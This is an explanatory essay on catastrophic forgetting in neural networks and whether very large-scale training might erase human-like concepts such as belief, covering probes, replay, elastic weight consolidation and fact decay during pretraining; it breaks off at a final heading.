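# Catastrophic forgetting and the loss of human-like concepts in very large-scale training

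## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp fall in performance on earlier material that can follow when a neural network trains on new material. A network that has learned to recognise animals and then trains only on pictures of vehicles may soon do badly on animals. Engineers have mostly treated this as a practical nuisance, but discussions of AI safety also use the term in a more speculative argument about networks that keep improving as they train on enormous amounts of data. Such a network may acquire rough versions of human concepts early on, such as belief and intent, because they help it predict what people write and do. With far more training, it may arrive at something more accurate and lose the human-like versions. This possibility matters to anyone who hopes to instruct a powerful AI system in ordinary words or check its reasoning by looking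 inside it.

### The exchange of June 2024

The argument took this form in the comments under John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), was looking for the one belief behind most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a much more pessimistic writer on the same problem. His best guess was that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that very different minds converge on many of the same concepts, and therefore expects AI systems to have alien ontologies. An ontology is the set of concepts a mind or model uses to represent the world. As AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* explains, a good ontology has far fewer parts than a full description of its subject, so it allows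 accurate predictions with much less computation. Wentworth gave Yudkowsky's view of natural abstraction perhaps a 10–20% chance of being right.

One reader did not see the difficulty, since a system able to talk with people about human concepts would surely be able to use them. Wentworth answered with a toy model of an AI that represents the whole world directly in terms of quantum fields, the entities of the most fundamental well-tested theory of matter. Such a model contains simulated people, and so in some sense contains human concepts, but it doesn't use those concepts in its reasoning. He added that presumably nobody expects a strong AI to work this way, and said later in the thread that he was playing devil's advocate.

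In *All of dxu's Comments + Replies*, the commenter dxu then extended the example by imagining that people train the quantum-field model to predict the text of a philosopher's book. Training penalises each wrong word, so the model develops a procedure for reading words off the physics without anyone having to work one out. Given enough data, and a model large enough to represent whole regions of the physical universe, hypotheses about the actual state of that universe begin to outperform hypotheses built on "some kind of lossy approximation of that state". The approximations dxu listed were "intent", "belief", "agent" and "subjective state". dxu granted that the computation is intractable and offered the physics only as the extreme case. There may be many other concepts between everyday psychology and quantum fields, and those available to people need not be the same as those available to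 the model.

The term "catastrophic forgetting" came from the other party to the exchange, Ebenezer Dukakis, who was sceptical. He asked whether the concern could fairly be made concrete this way: early in training, the model uses the lossy approximations because they are an easy way to improve its accuracy, but after training on a gigantic scale it loses them "due to catastrophic forgetting". He doubted that the problem deserved priority. He thought that training on so much English should leave a solid translation layer between the model's ontology and the language, and that any failures would be fairly obvious.

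dxu had described an end state, a very accurate model that does not think in terms of belief. Such a model might never have had the concept. Dukakis's restatement adds a history, in which the model first has the concept and then loses it, and a mechanism for the loss. Nobody can check the end state, because no one can build the quantum-field model. But researchers can look for the history and the mechanism in existing networks, which also learn things early in training and sometimes lose them.

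### How training works, with one example

In a short story, Mira puts her keys in a drawer and goes out. While she is away, Tom moves them to a coat pocket. Mira comes back for her keys and opens the...

The next word is "drawer" because Mira has not seen the keys move and acts on her false belief that they are still there. Psychologists use stories like this to test whether young children understand that other people can be wrong.

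A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far as input and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its computation depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model predicts the next token across a very large text collection. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning, which consists of shorter stages on smaller and more selective data.

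During pretraining a single number, the loss, measures how badly the model is doing. For one token it is

loss = −ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives "drawer" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that word; at 0.9 the loss is 0.11. Training works on the average over huge numbers of tokens.

Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For each weight *w*, the training program calculates how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

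new *w* = *w* − *η* × (∂loss/∂*w*),

where *η* sets the size of the step. The program does this for one batch of text after another. Nobody tells the network to form a concept of belief. The only thing the procedure responds to is the probability of the right token, and whatever internal arrangement raises that probability tends to grow.

Training on any text in the collection adjusts the same weights, so a step that improves predictions about Mira may make predictions about French grammar slightly worse. Researchers call this effect interference. The weights can also store only a limited amount of information, and this limit is the network's capacity. When new training damages old learning, a common remedy is replay, which means mixing some of the old data, or samples that resemble it, into the new data. To track what a network gains and loses during training, researchers save checkpoints,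 which are copies of all the weights at particular moments, and run the same tests on each copy.

A model that names the last place the keys turned up would answer "pocket" instead of "drawer". It could get to "drawer" by using a variable for where Mira thinks the keys are, which changes when she sees something happen and stays the same while she is out. That variable is a concept in the sense used here, meaning a variable about the world that the network's internal activity encodes and that its later computation can use. The concept is also lossy, because it summarises everything going on in Mira's head and discards some information that would improve prediction. For example, Mira may try her coat first out of habit when she is in a hurry, which her belief about the keys does not capture.

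An invented example shows why a rough concept might nevertheless come first. Suppose that a model without the belief variable gives the right word a probability of 0.5 in stories like this one, that the variable raises it to 0.9, and that also tracking habit and hurry raises it to 0.97. The rough concept cuts the loss by 0.59 and the refinement by only 0.07 more, though the refinement probably takes more data to learn and more capacity to store. Real gains may not follow this pattern. Where they do, the rough concept provides most of the reduction in loss, and the pressure to refine it is weak.

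### Looking for a concept inside the network

As the model reads the story, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be written as a vector *h*. Researchers have found that many recognisable properties correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Such a direction, in activations or in weights, is called a feature. If **v** is the direction for "this character thinks the object is in the drawer", then the dot product **v**·*h* measures how strongly that property is present at that point in the story.

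A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal activity. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. To build one for belief, researchers would run many stories through the network, label each with where the character thinks the object is, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. In many of the stories, the character has to be wrong about where the object is, because otherwise the probe may detect the object's actual location instead of the character's belief.

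The probe also has to be small, since a large one could compute Mira's belief from other information in the activations, and its success would then be little evidence about the network. This matters in the quantum-field case because the physical state of Mira's brain presumably settles what she believes. A powerful enough probe could therefore extract "belief" from a perfect physical simulation of her, even if the model never did so in its own reasoning. Wentworth concedes that human concepts are embedded in his toy model "in some sense", but only in the sense that such a probe could extract them.

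A concept is *encoded* if a probe can read it, *expressed* if the model's outputs show it, as when the model completes the story with "drawer", and *used* if changing it inside the network changes the outputs. Researchers can test for use by intervening partway through the story, for example by subtracting a multiple of **v** from the activations and checking whether the completion changes from "drawer" to "pocket". A concept can meet one of these definitions but not another. A probe may read a belief variable that doesn't affect the model's outputs, and a model may write "drawer" for reasons unrelated to belief.

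### Four steps that all have to hold

In these terms, the claim has four steps, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The network learns the human-like concept early in training.
2. Something more accurate comes within the network's reach.
3. The better predictor erases the old concept and does not merely join it.
4. The erasure makes a difference to what the system does, or to what people can do with it.

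Early learning is the easiest of these to check, because checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) exist. A probe for belief should succeed on some early checkpoints, and interventions should show that the model uses the information the probe reads. If the concept appears only late in training, or only in the largest models, then the claim that it is an easily learned early approximation is wrong about belief, even if it is right about simpler concepts.

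A network can adopt a better set of concepts only if gradient descent can get from the old weights to the new ones by small steps, and if the result fits the model's capacity and the computation it can spend on each token. A more accurate description may not meet these conditions. Quantum field theory is more accurate than folk psychology, but no network will ever use it to finish a story about keys. Compactness, which AI Impacts counts among the virtues of an ontology, matters a great deal when capacity and computation are limited. Charlie Steiner (2022), in a piece from his *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, describes a further obstacle that he calls laziness: once a network has found one way of solving a problem, a second way doesn't raise its score, so training does little to develop one. A strictly better way does raise the score, though by the invented numbers above it may not be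 by much.

The argument is most open to objection where it claims that training erases concepts. The loss contains no penalty for having a spare concept. If a model comes to predict Mira from her habits and her hurry, no term in the loss pushes gradient descent to remove the variable for where she thinks the keys are. The reader whose question prompted Wentworth's toy model made a similar point about people, noting that physicists with graduate training can still answer a question in ordinary mechanics without bringing in relativity or quantum effects. Another commenter in the same thread, formerly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Yudkowsky's organisation), recalled that Yudkowsky had once been fairly relaxed about a related problem. He had thought that the idea of carbon atoms in diamond is a stable concept, and that "you don't forget how to ride a bike". The commenter was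 not sure whether he still thought so. Human memory is a doubtful guide to gradient descent, and physicists keep ordinary mechanics partly because it saves effort, which may or may not be a factor for a network.

dxu worries that erasure matters in cases that training does not cover. In the cases it does cover, a reader loses nothing if the improved model still writes "drawer", and does so more reliably than before. When the model predicts an existing book, every word has a right answer, and many different internal targets produce the same right answers. The model might be tracking the philosopher's opinions, the sound waves in one part of the room where the philosopher spoke, or the state of the transistors in a computer that stored the text. These targets give different answers once people ask what the philosopher *would* have thought of some new problem. With no philosopher there to answer,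 training no longer penalises the model for tracking the transistors instead of the opinions. A model that represents people as having beliefs at least has a natural candidate for what the question is about.

A more modest version of the same step concerns tools. Researchers may build a probe for belief on one checkpoint and rely on it to monitor later ones. The probe will stop working if the representation it reads disappears, whether or not the model's outputs change.

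### Four things that "loss" can mean

In machine learning, "loss" means the number that gradient descent reduces. "Losing a concept" uses the word in a different sense, and the phrase covers several conditions that look different inside the model.

A concept may be *overwritten*, meaning that training on new data damages it. Suppose developers take the model that handles Mira correctly and train it for a long time on nothing but tax law. This training changes weights that the belief variable depended on, and the data includes no stories that would reverse those changes, so the model gets worse at reasoning about false beliefs.

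*Displacement* requires no change in the mixture of training text, which still includes stories. The model starts to use a more accurate concept in place of the belief variable. Its predictions improve, and the older variable fades.

Sometimes the concept remains *encoded but not expressed*. Later training may have taught the model to answer such questions another way, such as by always reporting where the object really is, while the activations still contain the variable for Mira's belief. A different prompt or a little retraining may get the model to use the concept again, which would hardly be possible if the concept were gone.

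The concept may also remain *encoded but not used*. A probe can still decode where Mira thinks the keys are, but the model computes the answer "drawer" without using that variable, so changing the variable does not change the answer. This could be a lasting state or an intermediate stage in displacement, and a single checkpoint cannot show which.

The tests from the previous pages ought to come out as follows on the story of the keys.

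| Condition | Small probe reads Mira's belief? | Model writes "drawer"? | Changing the belief variable changes the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten | No | No, except by luck | Nothing left to change |
| Displaced | No | Yes, at least as reliably as before | Nothing left to change |
| Encoded but not expressed | Yes | No | Depends on where the link has broken |
| Encoded but not used | Yes | Often, by another route | No |

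In its standard sense, catastrophic forgetting means only overwriting, in which training on new material sharply lowers performance on the old. The claim from the 2024 thread depends mainly on displacement, in which the data stay the same and performance rises. A network that had lost the concept of belief through displacement would show none of the signs engineers use to recognise catastrophic forgetting. Before Dukakis, Steiner had also stretched the term, using it for a network that finds a strictly better way of solving its problem and may then forget the previous way.

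Displacement and ordinary overwriting may be connected, which partly justifies borrowing the term "catastrophic forgetting". While the belief variable helps the model predict text, any update that damages it raises the loss on stories like Mira's, and later updates repair it. Once a better predictor displaces the variable, damage to it no longer raises the loss, so the repairs stop. Interference from all the other text could then gradually overwrite the old concept, even though nothing in training acts against it directly.

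## How new training overwrites old learning

Overwriting is the form of loss that researchers have studied longest, and it appears even in very small networks. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add (described in French, 1999, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*). The network first trained on the 17 sums that add 1 to a number from 1 to 9, in either order, until it got all of them right. It then trained on the 17 sums that add 2 in the same way. Within one to five rounds, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and after 15 rounds the network got none of them right. Both sets included 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, and even the answers to those got much worse when the new training began.

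People who worked with such networks already expected new learning to disturb old learning somewhat, but not this badly. In an older experiment, Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs such as the nonsense syllable "dax" with "regal", and then learn the same syllables with new adjectives. People forgot the first list gradually as they learned the second. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, its recall of the first list collapsed.

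Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same collapse in networks that learned to reproduce patterns one after another. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned patterns as they learned new ones, and adding more units did not help. He also found that with more learning, the networks often became worse at telling studied patterns from new ones, whereas people get better at this.

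A network that scores zero on old material may still retain some of what it learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn material it seemed to have lost, and it often relearned very quickly. Some of the old learning must therefore have survived in the weights, although the outputs no longer showed it. But French adds that later work found cases where this was not so.

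### What a step on new data does to the old loss

Call the old material A and the new material B, and write L_A and L_B for the network's average loss on each. Let θ stand for the whole list of weights. The gradient ∇L_A is then a list of the same length, which gives the rate at which L_A changes as each weight rises. One step of gradient descent on B changes the weights by

Δθ = −η ∇L_B.

The old material does not enter into this step at all. Its loss changes anyway, because it depends on the same weights, and near the current weights the change is roughly

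change in L_A ≈ ∇L_A · Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H_A Δθ.

Here H_A is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the old loss, or how sharply it bends as the weights move. For a small step the second term is tiny, and the first works out at

−η ∇L_A · ∇L_B.

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the step on B also lowers the loss on A. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) calls this transfer, and calls the opposite case, a negative dot product, interference. A story about a mislaid wallet probably changes the weights in much the same way as the story of Mira's keys, so training on one helps with the other.

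Transfer and interference both depend on shared weights, so keeping old and new learning apart to prevent interference also limits transfer. In early work, French tried to reduce the overlap between a network's internal representations by making them sparser, with only a few units active at a time. The networks forgot much less as long as they didn't have too many patterns to learn, but such sparse representations also generalise worse to new examples.

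Now suppose that the network has finished learning A. Its gradient on A is zero, so the first term vanishes. If Δθ stands for the whole distance that the weights travel while the network learns B, the damage is

½ Δθᵀ H_A Δθ.

The weights start at a minimum of L_A, where a small step in any direction either raises the loss or leaves it unchanged, so this quantity cannot be negative. Where the approximation holds, training on B cannot improve A and at best leaves it unchanged.

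Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, use this formula to derive an upper limit on forgetting of ½λ‖Δθ‖², where λ is the largest curvature in any direction and ‖Δθ‖ is how far the weights move during the second task. A network should therefore forget less if it settles in a wide valley, where curvature is low, on the first task, or if its weights move less on the second. They tested this on handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in one fixed way for the first task and another for the second. They compared two training recipes, only one of which favoured wide valleys. The forgetting score was 1.61 with the favourable recipe on both tasks and 19.37 with the unfavourable one on both. It was 4.77 with the favourable recipe on only the first task and 12.45 with it on only the second, so the shape of the first valley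 mattered more.

The approximation is only reliable near the starting point. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that the ceiling is uninformative once the weights have moved arbitrarily far, but its experiments in that regime still show a clear correlation between curvature and forgetting. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) finds the same relation in models fine-tuned on one task after another, including safety tasks. The width of the first valley accounted for most of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.85).

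### A model with two weights

The smallest useful example has two weights and no hidden layers:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with loss ½(y − target)².

On a single example, the gradient is the error multiplied by the input, so training can only move the weights along the input's direction. Task A has one input, (1, 1), with a target of 2. The weights start at zero, increase equally, and stop at w = (1, 1), where the output is 1 + 1 = 2.

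Task B has one input, (1, 0), with a target of 0. The model currently answers 1. Since x₂ is 0, training changes only w₁, which falls from 1 to 0, leaving the weights at (0, 1). The model now answers B correctly, but on A it answers 1 instead of 2, for a loss of ½. The curvature formula gives exactly the same result because this loss is quadratic. Every entry of H_A is 1 and Δθ is (−1, 0), so ½ Δθᵀ H_A Δθ = ½.

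With a step size of 0.1, the first step takes w₁ from 1 to 0.9 and raises A's loss by only 0.005, all of it from the curvature term. By the second step, A's gradient is no longer zero and conflicts with B's, so the loss rises by a further 0.013. A's loss rises slowly at first because the weights start at its minimum, then faster as they move away.

This model could have solved both tasks with the weights (0, 2), which give 2 on A and 0 on B, but training on B didn't reach them. Any weights with w₁ = 0 solve B, and *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) shows that in linear models like this one, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest its starting point. From (1, 1), that is (0, 1). B's error is zero there, so training stops with w₂ still at the value that suited the old w₁.

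Training on A and B together reaches (0, 2), because the gradient of the combined loss, (error on A + error on B, error on A), is zero only when both errors are zero. Alternating between the tasks also works, though more slowly. Another round of A and then B takes the weights to (0, 1.5) and A's loss to ⅛, and a further round takes them to (0, 1.75) and 1/32. Evron and colleagues prove more generally that if some set of weights solves every task, cycling through the tasks drives forgetting towards zero. They also construct sequences without repeated tasks in which forgetting is as bad as possible.

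If B instead has the input (1, −1) and a target of 2, training moves the weights along (1, −1), from (1, 1) to (2, 0). One weight rises by as much as the other falls, so the model still answers 2 on A. Learning B doesn't change the answer on A because the two inputs are at right angles. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) introduces a training method based on this fact, which restricts each layer's weight changes to directions at right angles to the activity that the old data produced there.

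The input (1, 0), however, lies at 45 degrees to (1, 1), which is the worst possible angle. In a two-weight model, forgetting is proportional to sin²φ cos²φ, where φ is the angle between the inputs, if the first solution is always the same distance from one that solves both tasks. At 0 degrees the second task is just more practice at the first, and at 90 degrees training on the second doesn't affect the first. Evron and colleagues also find that intermediate angles cause the most forgetting after a single pass. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, saw the same pattern in image classifiers, which forgot most when the second set of images was moderately similar to the first. They reduced the forgetting by adding a third category of assorted other images to the first task, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently from familiar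 ones.

Having many more weights than the tasks require does not remove the problem. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) calculates forgetting in a linear model as the number of surplus weights grows without limit. At the middle of the paper's scale of task similarity, worst-case forgetting approaches 0.0625 rather than zero.

So forgetting happens when new learning overlaps with old and the old data is absent, and it can happen even in a network with plenty of spare capacity. A language model probably starts from a better position than McCloskey and Cohen's adding network. French reports that when McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain, it later learned new examples from that domain without catastrophic interference. The new examples resembled what the network already knew,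 so learning them required little change.

### Replaying text that the model wrote itself

The two-weight example shows why replaying old data should help. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) argued in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* that the brain does something similar. In their account, the hippocampus stores recent memories quickly and replays them later, so the neocortex can learn them gradually, interleaved with older ones.

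For a language model the old material is the pretraining text, which may be too large to keep at hand, or may be private to the company that collected it. But a language model can also write text that resembles its training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, use that text as the replay data. They freeze a copy of the model before the new training begins, sample text from the copy, and add a second term to the loss:

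L_total = L_downstream + λ L_replay.

L_downstream is the usual prediction loss on the new material, and λ sets how heavily the replay term counts. The version of the replay term that worked best is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

L_replay = average over *x* of [ln p_old(*x*) − ln p_new(*x*)],

where *x* is text sampled from the frozen copy, and p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the frozen copy and the model in training give to it. In practice the program compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. Suppose that in the story of the keys the frozen copy gives "drawer" 0.9 and "pocket" 0.1, and further training has brought the new model to 0.5 for each. The penalty at that point in the text is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities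 are the same.

Training on the sampled text with the ordinary next-token loss gives the same gradient on average, but a noisier one, because the loss treats the word the frozen copy happened to write as the only right answer.

Marek and colleagues first tried replay on a modern version of the 1989 experiment. They trained a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) with 2 million weights on four tasks, one after another. The tasks were adding three-digit numbers, reversing their digits, sorting their digits, and adding them but keeping only the last three digits of the result. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the network learned each new one. With replay, the network generated its own practice problems from the earlier tasks before starting each new one, and it forgot nothing.

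In a more realistic test, Marek and colleagues took a model with 205 million weights, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model's mathematics but raised its loss on text like its pretraining data. With LoRA, a popular alternative that trains only a small set of added weights, the model learned less mathematics and forgot more. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and it worked about as well when computed on the model's own samples as on real pretraining text.

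They also tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights that Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. To get replay text, they gave the model only the token that marks the beginning of a document, and it produced text resembling pretraining data, including research abstracts, retold fairy tales and computer code. They measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the scores, and the KL penalty prevented almost all of the drop.

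The KL penalty worked equally well on text taken from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. Training on the same text with the ordinary next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay at all, perhaps because Llama then had a second unfamiliar kind of text to learn. Replaying text that resembles the original training data is therefore not enough by itself. The KL penalty works because it keeps the model's predictions close to its earlier ones.

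### When there is no room left

Replay relies on a set of weights that fits both the old and new tasks, which may not exist. Suppose the two-weight model also has to learn a third task, C, with input (0, 1) and target 1. Task B requires w₁ = 0, C requires w₂ = 1, and A requires w₁ + w₂ = 2, so no weights can satisfy all three. Training on all three tasks at once settles at w = (⅓, 4/3), with an error of ⅓ on each. More replay can't improve on this, because training already includes the old data and two weights are too few to fit all three tasks.

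Marek and colleagues put the typical capacity of modern language models at 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can store perhaps 1.5 to 3 megabytes. How much of this capacity a network has used depends on how long it has trained. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of computation train on roughly 7 to 20 tokens per weight. But small models are cheaper to run after training, so developers often train them for much longer, in some cases on up to 60,000 tokens per weight.

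To test the effect of saturation, Marek and colleagues compared two models of 6 million weights, one trained on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, or about 100 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, using the KL penalty to protect the earlier learning. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model got worse at English as it improved at Spanish, and changing λ only shifted the balance between the two.

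Larger sets of runs gave similar results. With a weak penalty, every model reached a fixed target on Spanish but forgot severely. With a strong penalty, the models forgot less, but those that were small or had trained for very long could not reach the target. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. Size still mattered less than replay. When the new material was mathematics, adding the KL penalty reduced forgetting much more than using a bigger model did.

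These experiments bear on the claim about training on a gigantic scale. If the amount of text grows while the network stays the same size, the network approaches a state in which it can learn something new only by losing something old, even while it is still training on the old text. A network that grows along with its training data need not reach that state. In a network that does, gradient descent will tend to remove whatever can be lost with the smallest increase in average loss. By the invented figures used earlier, that would be the refinement rather than the rough concept of belief, though much would also depend on how often words about belief appear in the text.

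Besides capacity, the step size used in training affects how much these small models forget. Marek and colleagues pretrained further models of 6 million weights on English to the same loss, using different step sizes, and then fine-tuned them on Spanish to the same loss. Models forgot least when they were pretrained with large steps and fine-tuned with small ones. The curvature formula suggests that this is because large steps in pretraining tend to leave a network in a flatter valley, which reduces H_A, and small steps in fine-tuning reduce how far it drifts. Small steps slow training, however, and below a certain size they don't reduce forgetting any further. With replay, the models could be fine-tuned with large steps and finish much sooner without the forgetting that large steps otherwise cause.

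Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones companies deploy, and most of the experiments add only one new task. Marek and colleagues infer spare capacity from a model's size and pretraining loss rather than measuring the stored information directly. The difference between 20 and 17,000 tokens per weight is large enough that the basic finding probably doesn't depend on these details, but the comparison doesn't establish a threshold for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

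### Elastic weight consolidation

An earlier remedy needs no old data while the network learns the new task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation, which makes the weights that matter most to the old task harder to move. While the network learns B, it minimises

L = L_B + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − a_i)²,

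where the sum runs over all the weights, θ_i is the current value of weight i, a_i is its value at the end of training on A, and F_i is an estimate of how much that weight matters to A. Each weight behaves as though a spring held it to its old value, with a stiffness of F_i.

F_i comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's output probabilities are to each weight. Near a minimum of the loss, F_i equals the loss's second derivative with respect to that weight, so the penalty is a simplified form of ½ Δθᵀ H_A Δθ. It keeps the entries of H_A for individual weights and drops those for pairs of different weights. For a model with a billion weights, the full H_A would have 10¹⁸ entries, so some simplification like this is unavoidable.

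In the two-weight model, the simplification makes elastic weight consolidation miss a solution to both tasks, because it penalizes every departure from (1, 1), the weights after task A. Both weights have F = 1 at that point. With λ = 1, training on B now stops at (½, 1), because the penalty on w₁ pulls it halfway back to 1. The loss on A is ⅛ instead of ½, but the loss on B is also ⅛ when it could have been zero. The penalty with the full table would be ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which stays at zero if one weight rises as much as the other falls, so training would reach (0, 2) and solve both tasks.

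Protecting each weight according to its importance to the old task helps considerably in larger networks, because some weights matter much more than others. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first task fairly well but left the network unable to learn the second properly. When the penalty depended on each weight's importance, the network learned many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in errors.

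They also had a single network learn ten Atari games in turn. Human-level play on all ten would earn the maximum total score of 10. With plain gradient descent the total never reached 1, while the network with elastic weight consolidation learned to play several games. That network also replayed recent experience and had a few settings specific to each game, so elastic weight consolidation was not its only protection against forgetting. In a replication that reuses the original paper's title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) again found much less forgetting with elastic weight consolidation than with plain training, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

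### Outputs and the concepts behind them

Replay and elastic weight consolidation protect a network's outputs on old data, but they do not directly protect the concepts that produced those outputs. Marek and colleagues define forgetting as a change in outputs on prior data, and their KL penalty is zero for any network that gives the same probabilities as the frozen copy, however it computes them. Elastic weight consolidation restricts changes to a weight only to the extent that they would alter the old outputs. A model trained with either method should still write "drawer" in stories like Mira's, but neither method requires it to use a variable for where she thinks the keys are.

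Methods that preserve a network's outputs often seem to preserve its internal representations too. Ramasesh and colleagues compared the activity inside their image classifiers before and after training on a second task, and found that forgetting came mostly from changes in the layers nearest the output. When they restored only those layers to their earlier weights, much of the lost accuracy on the first task returned. Elastic weight consolidation and replay both worked mainly by keeping these layers stable. But the same paper describes another method, weight orthogonalization, that prevents forgetting while allowing arbitrarily large changes in those layers. Gradient projection gives a stronger guarantee because it keeps each layer's response nearly fixed as well as the final answer, but only for the old data.

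Even the two-weight model can keep its old output while changing how it computes it. After task A its weights were (1, 1), so its output of 2 depended equally on both inputs. Learning the input (1, −1) moved the weights to (2, 0). The loss on A stayed at zero throughout, so by the usual measure the model forgot nothing, but its output on A now comes entirely from the first input. The new training also changed the model's output for (0, 1), an input that appears in neither task, from 1 to 0.

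## What is forgotten within a single pretraining run

In the experiments on overwriting, new material replaces the old at some point in training. Most of pretraining has no such switch, because developers shuffle the text collection before they start. Every batch is a random sample of the whole collection, so stories like Mira's appear about as often near the end of the run as near the beginning.

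### Why shuffling protects common abstractions

Suppose that stories, tax law and every other kind of text make up shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the collection. Training then reduces

L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …,

and the average step is

Δθ = −η (p₁∇L₁ + p₂∇L₂ + …).

In a single pretraining run, every kind of text contributes its own term to the training step, unlike in training on new data alone. Later stories can therefore repair the damage done to the belief variable by training on tax law. Anything that still lowers the loss keeps receiving gradient, in proportion to how often it comes up and how much it helps when it does.

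That is only true on average, because a batch is a finite sample. OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, used batches of about 4.2 million tokens in its first 7-billion-weight version. If each document has 1,000 tokens and one document in a thousand depends on somebody's mistaken belief, a batch contains about four such documents, and only one or two batches in a hundred contain none. A fact that appears in one document in 100 million appears about once in 24,000 batches. Between appearances, thousands of steps change the weights that store the fact, and no text in those batches corrects those changes.

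Training also reinforces the belief variable through texts that have little else in common, such as court reports, jokes and forum arguments, but it reinforces the fact only through text that mentions that fact or something close to it.

### How fast a single fact fades

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) reported an early forgetting curve in *Memorization Without Overfitting*. They took partly trained models, trained them once on a held-out batch of Wikipedia text, and then resumed normal training on other text from the same source. As training continued, they measured the share of tokens in the held-out batch for which the model's top guess was right. This share fell quickly, then more slowly, and levelled off at a higher level in larger models. Part of that final level isn't memory of the batch, because the models would have guessed some of the tokens without ever seeing it, and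 larger models guess more of those.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, got round this by using facts that no model could have known. They had GPT-4 write 120 descriptions of things that don't exist, including a government of Mars led by someone called Zorgon. They then resumed OLMo's pretraining from saved checkpoints, inserted the descriptions into the original data, and tracked the log probability of key phrases after every step. Each exposure produced an immediate gain, which then began to fade. The fraction *R* of the gain that remained fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of time:

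R(t) ≈ a × log₁₀(τ/t).

*t* is the amount of training since the last exposure, *a* is the fraction lost each time *t* grows tenfold, and τ is the value of *t* at which the line reaches zero. When the 7-billion-weight model was trained from its 500-billion-token checkpoint and given the same passage ten times, *a* was 0.25 and τ was about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 batches.

With these two numbers, we can compare facts that come up at different intervals. In the last column below, we assume that the gains from separate mentions fade independently and add up. The experiment gives this some support, since the first exposure added the most and later ones each added about the same amount.

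| Batches between mentions | Share of one mention's gain left when the next arrives | Total left from all earlier mentions, in units of one mention's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 27 |
| 1,000 | 35% | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.12 |
| 30,000 | 0% | 0 |

The first and third rows differ a hundredfold in frequency and more than two hundredfold in what the model retains. In practice, the total stops growing once the model predicts the fact well, because little loss is left to remove. Chang, Park and colleagues describe a learnability threshold, a maximum interval between mentions of a fact beyond which the model never learns it, however long training lasts. They followed the decay for only about 1,500 batches, so the threshold is an extrapolation. On any reading of the table, though, a concept that nearly every batch exercises is much safer than any of these facts.

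Varied and more general learning also seemed to last longer. Training on ten paraphrases of a passage raised the probabilities less than training on ten exact copies did, but the gains faded more slowly, and by the end the two were about equal. Some test questions required the model to combine several sentences of a description. Performance on these improved least, but in five of six comparisons on the larger model it faded more slowly than memory for the exact wording.

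### What newer studies add

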